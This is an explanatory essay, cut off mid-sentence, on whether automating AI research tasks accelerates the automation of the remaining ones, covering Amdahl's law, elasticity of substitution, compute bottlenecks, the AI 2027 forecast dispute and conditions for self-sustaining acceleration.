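# Does automating the tasks AI can already do speed up the automation of the rest?

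## The two arguments and the terms they use

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that build the most advanced systems now use them for part of this work, especially writing code, and forecasters disagree about where this leads. The feedback argument is that every research task AI takes over speeds up research, which brings the next task within AI's reach sooner. The selection argument is that AI has so far taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so its success with them is weak evidence about the rest, and progress may stall when those tasks run out.

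### One research project and its parts

Suppose a team at an AI company wants to know whether a language model learns more from the same amount of training when its training text contains more computer code. The team has to choose that question over dozens of others, design an experiment (how many models to train, how large, and on what mixtures of text), write the code, run it, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Each of these steps is a task, meaning a piece of work with a result that somebody else can use.

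*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides such work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor the run for crashes, and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, and decide which ideas deserve computing power. In the example, the scientists' tasks come at the start and end of the project, and the engineers' tasks, where AI has so far helped most, come in the middle.

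An AI system assists a researcher when it suggests lines for a program the researcher is writing, and it automates the task when it takes an instruction and returns a working program. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't draw a sharp line between assistance and automation, because real workflows mix the two. The difference still matters for the feedback argument, because an assisted task takes up a researcher's time and can go no faster than the researcher does.

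Handing over a task requires specification, which means stating what to do and what counts as done, and verification, which means judging whether the result is good. Both are fairly easy for the coding step. The team can list the models and mixtures it wants and quickly test whether the program runs, though a subtle bug may slip through. Choosing the question is hard to specify and verify, because nobody can write down in advance what makes a question worth asking, and the team may not know for months whether it asked a good one.

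Some tasks are easy to specify but hard to check, and others are the reverse. "Find a mixture of text that will still be the best for a model a hundred times larger" takes one sentence to specify, but checking the answer means training the larger model. A clear chart is hard to describe beforehand but easy to recognise. A task is hard to check when there is no cheap, quick and reliable test of the result.

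Running the experiment takes computing power, or compute, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Training compute is used to produce the model that the company will actually use, and experimental compute is used for trials like the team's small models. If the chips are busy, a program that AI wrote in ten minutes waits in the same queue as one that took a person a week. Compute is therefore a possible bottleneck, an input that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other parts become.

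### The feedback argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

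Good's machine already beats people at everything, so he never had to ask what happens while machines do only some of the work. (He did remark that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination.) The present dispute is about that in-between period. In its strongest form the feedback argument runs:

1. AI systems already do some AI R&D tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment.
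2. When they do, AI R&D as a whole goes faster.
3. Faster AI R&D produces more capable AI systems sooner.
4. More capable systems will be able to do the tasks that people still do, including choosing questions and interpreting results. *(The selection side denies this.)*
5. So each task that AI takes over brings forward the automation of the rest.

The best support for the disputed premise is that, according to Toner and colleagues, each new generation of models so far has taken on research tasks that previously needed a person. They also describe a case where the loop is unusually short, because AI was producing the material from which the next AI would learn. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. In reinforcement learning, a system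 attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. An environment is the task together with the means of scoring it.

So far, the conclusion is only that the remaining tasks will be automated sooner than they otherwise would be. An explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster without more researchers or chips, requires the much stronger condition that each round of improvement speeds up research enough for the next to come sooner.

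### The selection argument

This argument has an older source in philosophy and labour economics. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. A programmer had to spell out every step, so computers replaced people in routine work with explicit rules, but not in work that relied on judgment and common sense.

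Modern AI learns from examples and scores, so nobody has to write out the steps any more. Somebody, or some program, still has to tell good results from bad ones. That moves the difficulty from saying how to do a task to saying what counts as having done it well. The selection argument starts from there:

1. The AI R&D tasks that AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and to verify.
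2. This is a large part of the reason why AI can do them.
3. The tasks that remain are mostly hard to specify, hard to verify, or both.
4. Getting better at work with a clear score does not by itself make AI good at work without one, and faster research of the same kind will not close the gap. *(The feedback side denies this.)*
5. So the automation achieved so far tells forecasters little about when, or whether, AI will do the rest.

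There is evidence linking AI's skill at a task to how easily the task can be scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that any task that can be graded automatically can become a reinforcement learning environment, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. It is harder to say how strong the effect is and whether it will last.

A deeper version of the argument is that a list of tasks doesn't fully describe a project. Steve Newman, a co-organiser of the CSET workshop, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that the parts of a large project are not cleanly separated and that information from one part affects work on others. In the example, whoever ran the experiment may remember that one model crashed halfway and had to restart. That detail is not in any task description, but it could affect how the team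 should interpret an odd result.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point about radiology in a remark that Willison (2025) reposted. He knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suspected that most people would deny that their own job could be automated by splitting it into well-defined tasks and automating each one, but would find this plausible for jobs they understand less well.

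A writer at METR offers a reasonable reply on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which is that human work becomes easier to split up as it gets longer. It makes little sense to divide the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts and do them in parallel. AI systems that could reliably do two-week tasks might then make headway on projects of any size, with some systems managing and others carrying out the pieces. But the writer doubts that this would fully work, and guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out. On that guess, specification alone would take a third as long as the original project, and it is the sort of work that the selection side expects to remain.

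The selection argument also shows less than many of its users suppose. If the tasks automated so far are an unrepresentative sample, we cannot safely extrapolate from them to the remaining tasks. This does not imply that the remaining tasks are very hard, so anyone who predicts a stall needs separate grounds.

### How both can be right

The feedback argument is about how fast research goes, while the selection argument is about how much research the remaining tasks will take. The wait until the next task is automated is roughly the amount of research it takes divided by the speed of research, and a claim about one of these quantities doesn't settle the other.

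Suppose, to use invented figures, that people working without AI would need ten years to build AI that can choose good research questions, and that automated coding triples the pace of research. The wait falls to three years and four months. If the selection side is right about the difficulty, and the work would take sixty years without AI, the same tripling leaves a wait of twenty years. In that case research has sped up as the feedback side claimed, but the next task is still further off than extrapolating from coding would suggest.

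The two sides disagree mainly about whether the research that AI speeds up will produce AI that is good at work that is hard to score. This could happen in two ways. Skill gained on scored tasks might carry over to unscored ones, or researchers with more time and better tools might find new ways to train AI for hard-to-check work. Someone who expects a stall has to doubt both, because either one would be enough for acceleration if it led to progress faster than the difficulty grows.

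### Where the two sides meet

In the CSET report, Toner and colleagues present the two arguments as an exchange between two people. One points to the growing share of tasks that AI can do and expects automating them to speed up the automation of the rest. The other replies that these tasks differ systematically from the rest in that they are unusually easy to delineate, describe and assess. If the reply is correct, quick gains mean only "rapid progress towards hitting the next wall". Toner and colleagues credit the reply to Newman's essay.

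The workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society in July 2025. The exchange illustrates a broader finding, that each camp could explain away evidence against its view. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and expect models to catch up quickly once somebody improved it.

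To stop participants from talking past one another, the report separates several pictures of the future:

| Picture | What happens to research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work. A boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, and early obstacles soon fall. |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the work, but the research yields too little to sustain further gains, and capabilities level off. |
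| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some activities, while those it cannot do set the pace of the whole. |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over existing tasks, and further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. |

The feedback argument points towards the explosion, and the selection argument fits best with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one component of a system speeds up the whole only by a limited amount. The feedback argument can fail even if the selection argument is wrong, as in the fizzle, where AI might learn to do every task and still find improvements too scarce. In the expanding pie, the set of remaining tasks grows, a possibility that is not in either argument's list of premises.

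Helen Toner, the first author of the CSET report, had covered much of the same ground a few months earlier in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner 2025), a talk about three technical disagreements. The second was "how much can AI improve AI?" She cited two early signs of feedback. A Google system built on the company's language models had sped up the training of one such model by about 1%. The analyst Ajeya Cotra had also asked researchers and engineers, in informal conversations, how much AI tools helped them. Junior staff reported gains of 10 to 150%, and senior researchers reported 2 to 30%.

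Such figures express uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a person or team, so a gain of 150% is an uplift of 2.5. The gap between junior and senior staff is consistent with juniors doing more of the well-specified work, though casual self-reports are weak evidence. Toner attributed the modest gains largely to verification, since the tools made errors and people had to check their output. She also saw possible bottlenecks in research taste and in experiments that must take place in the real world, and she left open whether AI could come to handle those too.

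The other common measure is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model works.

Toner described two readings of the resulting chart. Some people extrapolated the horizon, which was doubling about every seven months, to month-long tasks by 2030. Others objected that a 50% success rate is of little practical use, and that the tasks were pieces of software and reasoning work isolated from any context. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raises a related puzzle. Horizons had by then reached about an hour, and most emails take less time than that to write, yet billions of people still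 write their own.

By early 2026, newer results gave some support to each side. Planned Obsolescence gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the test's tasks were still too hard for the model. On certain extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), AI agents seemed able to do work that would take a human more than a hundred hours. That gap supports the selection argument, since AI appears able to do jobs several times longer when they are precisely specified. The feedback argument gains support from the growth on METR's less tightly specified tasks, which shows that progress, at least within software, had not been confined to the best-specified work.

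However, tests have their own selection problem. Toner and colleagues note that AI evaluations drastically underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or lack a clear measure of success, because clean tasks are easier to set and score. They describe AI R&D as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, generating ideas and setting a research strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, but this helps only if the rungs are about equally far apart.

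## How much automating part of research speeds up the whole

The feedback argument works only if automating some research tasks speeds up research as a whole. The size of that speedup depends mostly on the tasks that are not automated. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with many processors, gives a first estimate.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose the project described earlier, on whether computer code in the training text helps a language model, takes a team 100 working days. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of those days and does them ten times as fast. Those tasks now take 8 days and the rest still take 20, so the whole project takes 28 days. That is about 3.6 times as fast as before (100/28).

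For the general formula, let f be the automated share of the original working time and s the speed-up on that share. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − f and the automated part takes f/s, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without bound, f/s approaches 0 and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). In the example that limit is 5, because even an infinitely fast AI leaves 20 days of other work. Going from tenfold to infinite speed on the automated tasks therefore raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 5, whereas automating half of the remaining 20 days would raise the limit from 5 to 10. At f = 0.99 the limit is 100. Each newly automated hour of work adds more to the speed-up than the one before, which helps the feedback argument. But most of the gain comes from the last tasks, which helps the selection side because it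 expects AI to struggle with those tasks.

f is a share of time, not of the number of tasks. An AI that does ninety out of a hundred tasks saves little time if the other ten took up most of the week.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work. AI agents take the place of processors, and 1 − f becomes the novel part of a job, which needs human thought. The paper also mentions a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, under which people with more capacity can take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. For example, a team that can now code with almost no effort might test twenty mixtures of text instead of three.

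### When the mix of work can change

Amdahl's law holds only if each unit of research needs the same tasks in the same proportions. To allow for some flexibility, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With two inputs A and B and equal weights, output is:

Y = (½·A^ρ + ½·B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one input can replace the other. At σ = 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of A leads a cost-minimising producer to use about 2% more A per unit of B. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

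Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that output is 1, and then A becomes 100 times more plentiful while B stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the change |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | about 30 |

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the exponent ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. More A can never raise it above 2. When the elasticity is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and output is (½·10 + ½)², or 30.25, and it keeps growing without limit as A increases. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that in the economy at large, labour and capital are at least weakly complementary today, so the scarcer of the two limits output.

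Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of this kind for AI research. AI can do a share f of the tasks, and researchers whose tasks it has taken over move to the rest. However much AI labour there is, research can speed up by at most:

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When AI can do 80% of the tasks, the maximum speedup is 5x at σ = 0, which is Amdahl's ceiling. It rises to 25x at σ = 0.5 and about 62x at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline.

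The speed-up of 25 is the product of two factors of 5. The first is Amdahl's, and it arises because moving all the researchers to the remaining fifth of the tasks gives those tasks five times as much labour. The second arises because a very large amount of automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Reaching the higher ceilings takes a great deal of AI labour. If AI supplied ten times as much labour as the human staff, the model's speed-up at σ = 0.5 would be 9.6.

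The speedup therefore depends heavily on σ, and there is little direct evidence about its value for research tasks. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth set it between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how capital and labour substitute for each other across the economy, which may be a poor guide to whether an AI company can make up for less judgment with more coding.

### Weak links

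When σ is below 1, the tasks done worst or most slowly hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call this case "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In their 2017 work on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that as machines make some tasks cheap, the slow tasks take up a growing share of costs, until progress on them determines overall growth. Tadepalli says this is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

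Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses matrix inversion as an example. Computers do this standard calculation very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody's productivity has grown by that much. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains will take longer to arrive.

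Some evidence from the same line of work supports the feedback argument. Jones and Tonetti estimate from US data that, task by task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. They argue that automating a task helps mainly because it moves the work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. An automated research task would therefore keep getting cheaper. With weak links, though, these later improvements add less and less to the total, as in the small step from 3.6 to 5 in the Amdahl example.

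### The dispute over AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people within about a year. The scenario set off an argument about whether Amdahl's law applies to such research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as a company's best programmer that works 30 times as fast and in many copies. They suppose it would make coding about 100 times faster. They accept that waiting for experiments, discussing the results and choosing what to do next would then become bottlenecks, and they guess that research overall would speed up by a factor of 5.

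That is more than Amdahl's law would allow on plausible shares of time. If writing and running experiments fills half of a researcher's time, a figure from one of AI 2027's own illustrations, making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole by just under 2. Reaching 5 under a fixed routine would require coding to fill about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland get there because they expect researchers to reorganise their work around cheap code:

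| Change in the way of working | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical AI copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor comes from concentrating compute on the best project. Companies now divide their chips among several teams, partly because a single team with all the chips would leave them idle while it wrote the next program. A team that went from a fifth of the compute to all of it might go only 1.5 times as fast. If the next program were ready almost at once, the team could go nearly five times as fast, so concentrating compute would be worthwhile. The factors multiply to about 5.8.

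AI 2027 also offers a more direct counterexample to Amdahl's law, in which an AI is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half the time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2. Yet research could more than double in pace, because each experiment would teach the company more. The law only covers the time a fixed piece of work takes, so it leaves out gains from choosing better work.

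Steve Newman answered in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that AI research involves many different activities, including cleaning data and designing evaluations, and that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each. He added that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, likely to arrive well after the skill of implementing them. That order seems right to me, and it is a problem for the counterexample, in which the AI gains the two skills in the opposite order.

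He also thought that research could not speed up by hundreds or thousands of times, as it does in the forecast's later stages, if AI failed to speed up even a small part of the work. In the discussion under the essay, he supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and that AI hardly helps with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research could go at most 100 times as fast.

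A commenter replied that this could not happen at the later milestones. AI 2027 defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, which leaves no research task that it does poorly. Even on the ten hard-to-automate activities, an AI only as good as a person would work 30 times faster. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI had reached each milestone. He added that he might expect such broadly defined milestones to take longer to reach. This shifts the disagreement from how fast research would go to how hard the remaining tasks are, especially messy ones whose results are hard to verify.

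The numbers behind the reply about reorganising work are a bigger problem for it than Newman's objection. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that all the factors in the table are guesses. When they extended the method to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a speed-up of 417, which they thought "feels too high". Two other methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers estimated both the separate factors and the overall effect. The separate factors multiplied to about 14, but the direct estimates of the overall effect averaged about 5. One likely reason is that the factors overlap, since a company that catches a bug before a run cannot also save compute by stopping that run early. If the table's 5.8 were inflated to the same degree, the true figure would be about 2, roughly what Amdahl's law gave. This calculation is shaky, but it suggests that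 reorganisation may add much less than the forecast assumes.

### Compute as an input that automation does not supply

The commenter's reply did not remove the limit set by the supply of chips. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians would surely speed up pure mathematics enormously, because mathematicians need little besides thought. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a larger AI workforce doesn't increase the supply, at least until it has helped to design, buy or build more.

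*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats experimental compute as a separate input to research, alongside human labour and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Any of these could become a bottleneck if the others cannot easily replace it. Running AI researchers also leaves fewer chips for experiments, although Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that 5% of a company's compute would be enough to run its superhuman coders. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so the ceilings of 25 and 62 apply only if a shortage of chips never delays experiments.

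Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly estimate how much a fixed supply of chips would limit the speedup. If everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. Based on informal polls, one with only six respondents, they guess that researchers would progress at 40% of their present pace with a tenth of their present compute, and at about 22% with a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7, so research would go about 7 times as fast instead of 30.

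### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company buys more compute per employee. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from the size of this response.

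When Whitfill and Wu measured raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models keep growing. A company with 100 times as much research compute can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before if its models also take 100 times as much compute to train. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

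The two results conflict because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of an experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. When companies spend a growing share on something whose relative price is rising, this suggests that they cannot easily replace it with labour.

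In the equal-weights formula above, if the elasticity is 2.58, 100 times as much labour with unchanged compute multiplies research effort by about 35. If the elasticity is zero, research effort doesn't change. The data are too weak to choose between these two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate because, as they acknowledge, it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their headcounts also don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources.

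The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate them differently in one of their checks, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. At 0.89, the hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by about 7. All these figures describe human labour, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, and AI labour may differ.

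### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times as much cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and there would be enough extra compute to run the copies.

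The researchers guessed that AI progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. In the equal-weights formula, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup to about 0.93, so the guesses imply elasticities between Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. The comparison is loose because the researchers were asked about AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs.

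They disagreed about how much more research better thinking could get out of the available compute. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI workforce that picked those more often could gain a lot. Some work needs little compute, such as writing better instructions for a model or fine-tuning it (giving a trained model a small amount of further training).

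The interviews included only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also don't independently support AI 2027, since Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same answers for one of their estimates of 25.

The distinction between small and large experiments may be the most useful part of the interviews. Small experiments are limited more by coding time than by compute, so automated coding would make many more of them possible. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have helped the much smaller GPT-2.

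If researchers could reliably predict large results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes such a factor but treats it as fixed. AI that was better than people at these predictions would raise it, easing the compute bottleneck without new chips. But such predictions are hard to check, as in the earlier example of finding the best mixture of text for a much larger model.

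## When the speed-up sustains itself

If AI doubles the pace of research and then stops getting better at research, progress gets a one-time boost. Progress keeps getting faster only if discoveries improve the AI that makes the next discoveries, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making them. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition whose parts an AI company could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up even while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. In a note for METR, two of them explain that they avoid the better-known term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback that makes growth explosive or fully autonomous.

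### Research with diminishing returns

They start from a model of innovation published in 1995 by Charles Jones, the economist who used the matrix example above. For AI, the model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method halves that compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

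The yearly improvement depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on the efficiency already reached:

improvement per year = L^λ · A^φ

Both exponents are elasticities: each is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. At φ = 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by about 0.5%. φ is the net effect of earlier discoveries on later ones, which they can make easier by providing better tools, or harder because researchers have already found the obvious ones.

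The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A:

growth rate = L^λ · A^(φ − 1)

When φ is below 1, a fixed group of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0.5, and AI permanently doubles every researcher's productivity. The growth rate doubles immediately. But by the time efficiency has quadrupled, A^(−0.5) has halved, and growth is back to its rate before the boost. The company's only gain is that it reached that level of efficiency sooner.

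History suggests that φ is well below 1 in most fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also do not find self-sustaining acceleration without further feedback.

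### The loop through capability

Jones's model doesn't allow for better technology producing better researchers. AI makes this possible, so Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, C, to the model. In what they call the core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms yield a more capable system from the same training compute, and that system helps find the next improvement in efficiency.

Let a be the percentage rise in capability that comes from 1% more efficiency, and b the percentage rise in the yearly improvement that comes from 1% more capability. The strength of the loop is their product, and it adds to the direct effect φ:

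total elasticity = φ + a·b

The acceleration sustains itself if this total exceeds 1. The growth rate is the yearly improvement in efficiency divided by the current level of efficiency, A. If a 1% increase in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%, the growth rate rises with each advance.

For example, when φ = 0.5 and a = 2, raising b from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the total from 0.9 to 1.1, and growth speeds up instead of slowing down. AI contributes to its own improvement at both values of b, so knowing that it does isn't enough to predict whether growth will speed up or slow down.

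The table shows the three regimes. Its last two columns assume that efficiency starts at 1, initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and has a constant total elasticity:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate once efficiency has risen tenfold | Efficiency after 2 years | Efficiency after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 of its start | 6 | 23 |
| 1 | unchanged | 9 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times its start | 18 | about 38,000 |

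Even at 0.8, efficiency rises 23-fold in four years, so progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. No real system would do that, because the elasticities would change first, for instance when compute for experiments ran short. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time. Saying that an acceleration sustains itself is a weaker claim, which can be true for a while and then stop being true.

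*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from Forethought, shows that these two claims differ more than the table suggests. Capability can reach infinity by a particular date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing each new model always took at least a month, only a limited number of rounds would fit into any period, and capability would stay finite. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any particular date, for example if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. The total elasticity then stays above 1 but approaches 1 over time.

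The condition also shows the gap in Good's argument, since progress keeps slowing if the total elasticity is below 1, even when machines do all the research. The condition holds human labour fixed but doesn't require it to be zero, so a self-sustaining acceleration could begin while people still do some of the work.

### What the available figures imply

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. Let λ now be the elasticity of the yearly improvement to research effort, and u the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability, so that b = λ·u. The condition φ + λ·u·a > 1 then becomes, after subtracting φ and dividing by 1 − φ:

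[λ/(1 − φ)] · u · a > 1

The term in square brackets is the return to research. Combining the inputs this way assumes that AI research runs into diminishing returns just as human research does, so past data can inform a forecast about AI researchers.

Nobody can observe λ or φ directly, but their combination, the return to research, can be estimated from growth rates. When efficiency grows steadily, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency, the staff of leading AI companies, and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

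To set a, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They define capability as the exponential of this score, so each point multiplies capability by the same factor. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 15 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of capability with respect to compute of 6.5. They assume better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute.

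The condition is now 1 · u · 6.5 > 1, so u has to exceed about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The product of the three terms is about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need, if each point makes engineers about 9% more productive. That 9% is a fourfold uplift spread evenly over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), the gap between the scores of Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers reported the fourfold uplift in the system card for a later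 model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which comes from people judging their own productivity, is very likely too high. They point to a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and criticised its staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, noting from its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

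Research also needs compute, so a fourfold uplift for engineers raises research effort by less than a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour's elasticity equals that share, the fourfold uplift raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam similarly puts the shortfall at a factor of 5 to 10.

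A second way to estimate u shows roughly what would have to change. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more computing time imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running those AI researchers. To reach the threshold of 0.15, that share would have to be about half at the upper estimate and about 100% at the lower one. AI companies don't publish this share, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

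The threshold itself is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the models and on how much of the training process they cover. With research effort still tripling each year, these are the thresholds that some of the estimates would imply:

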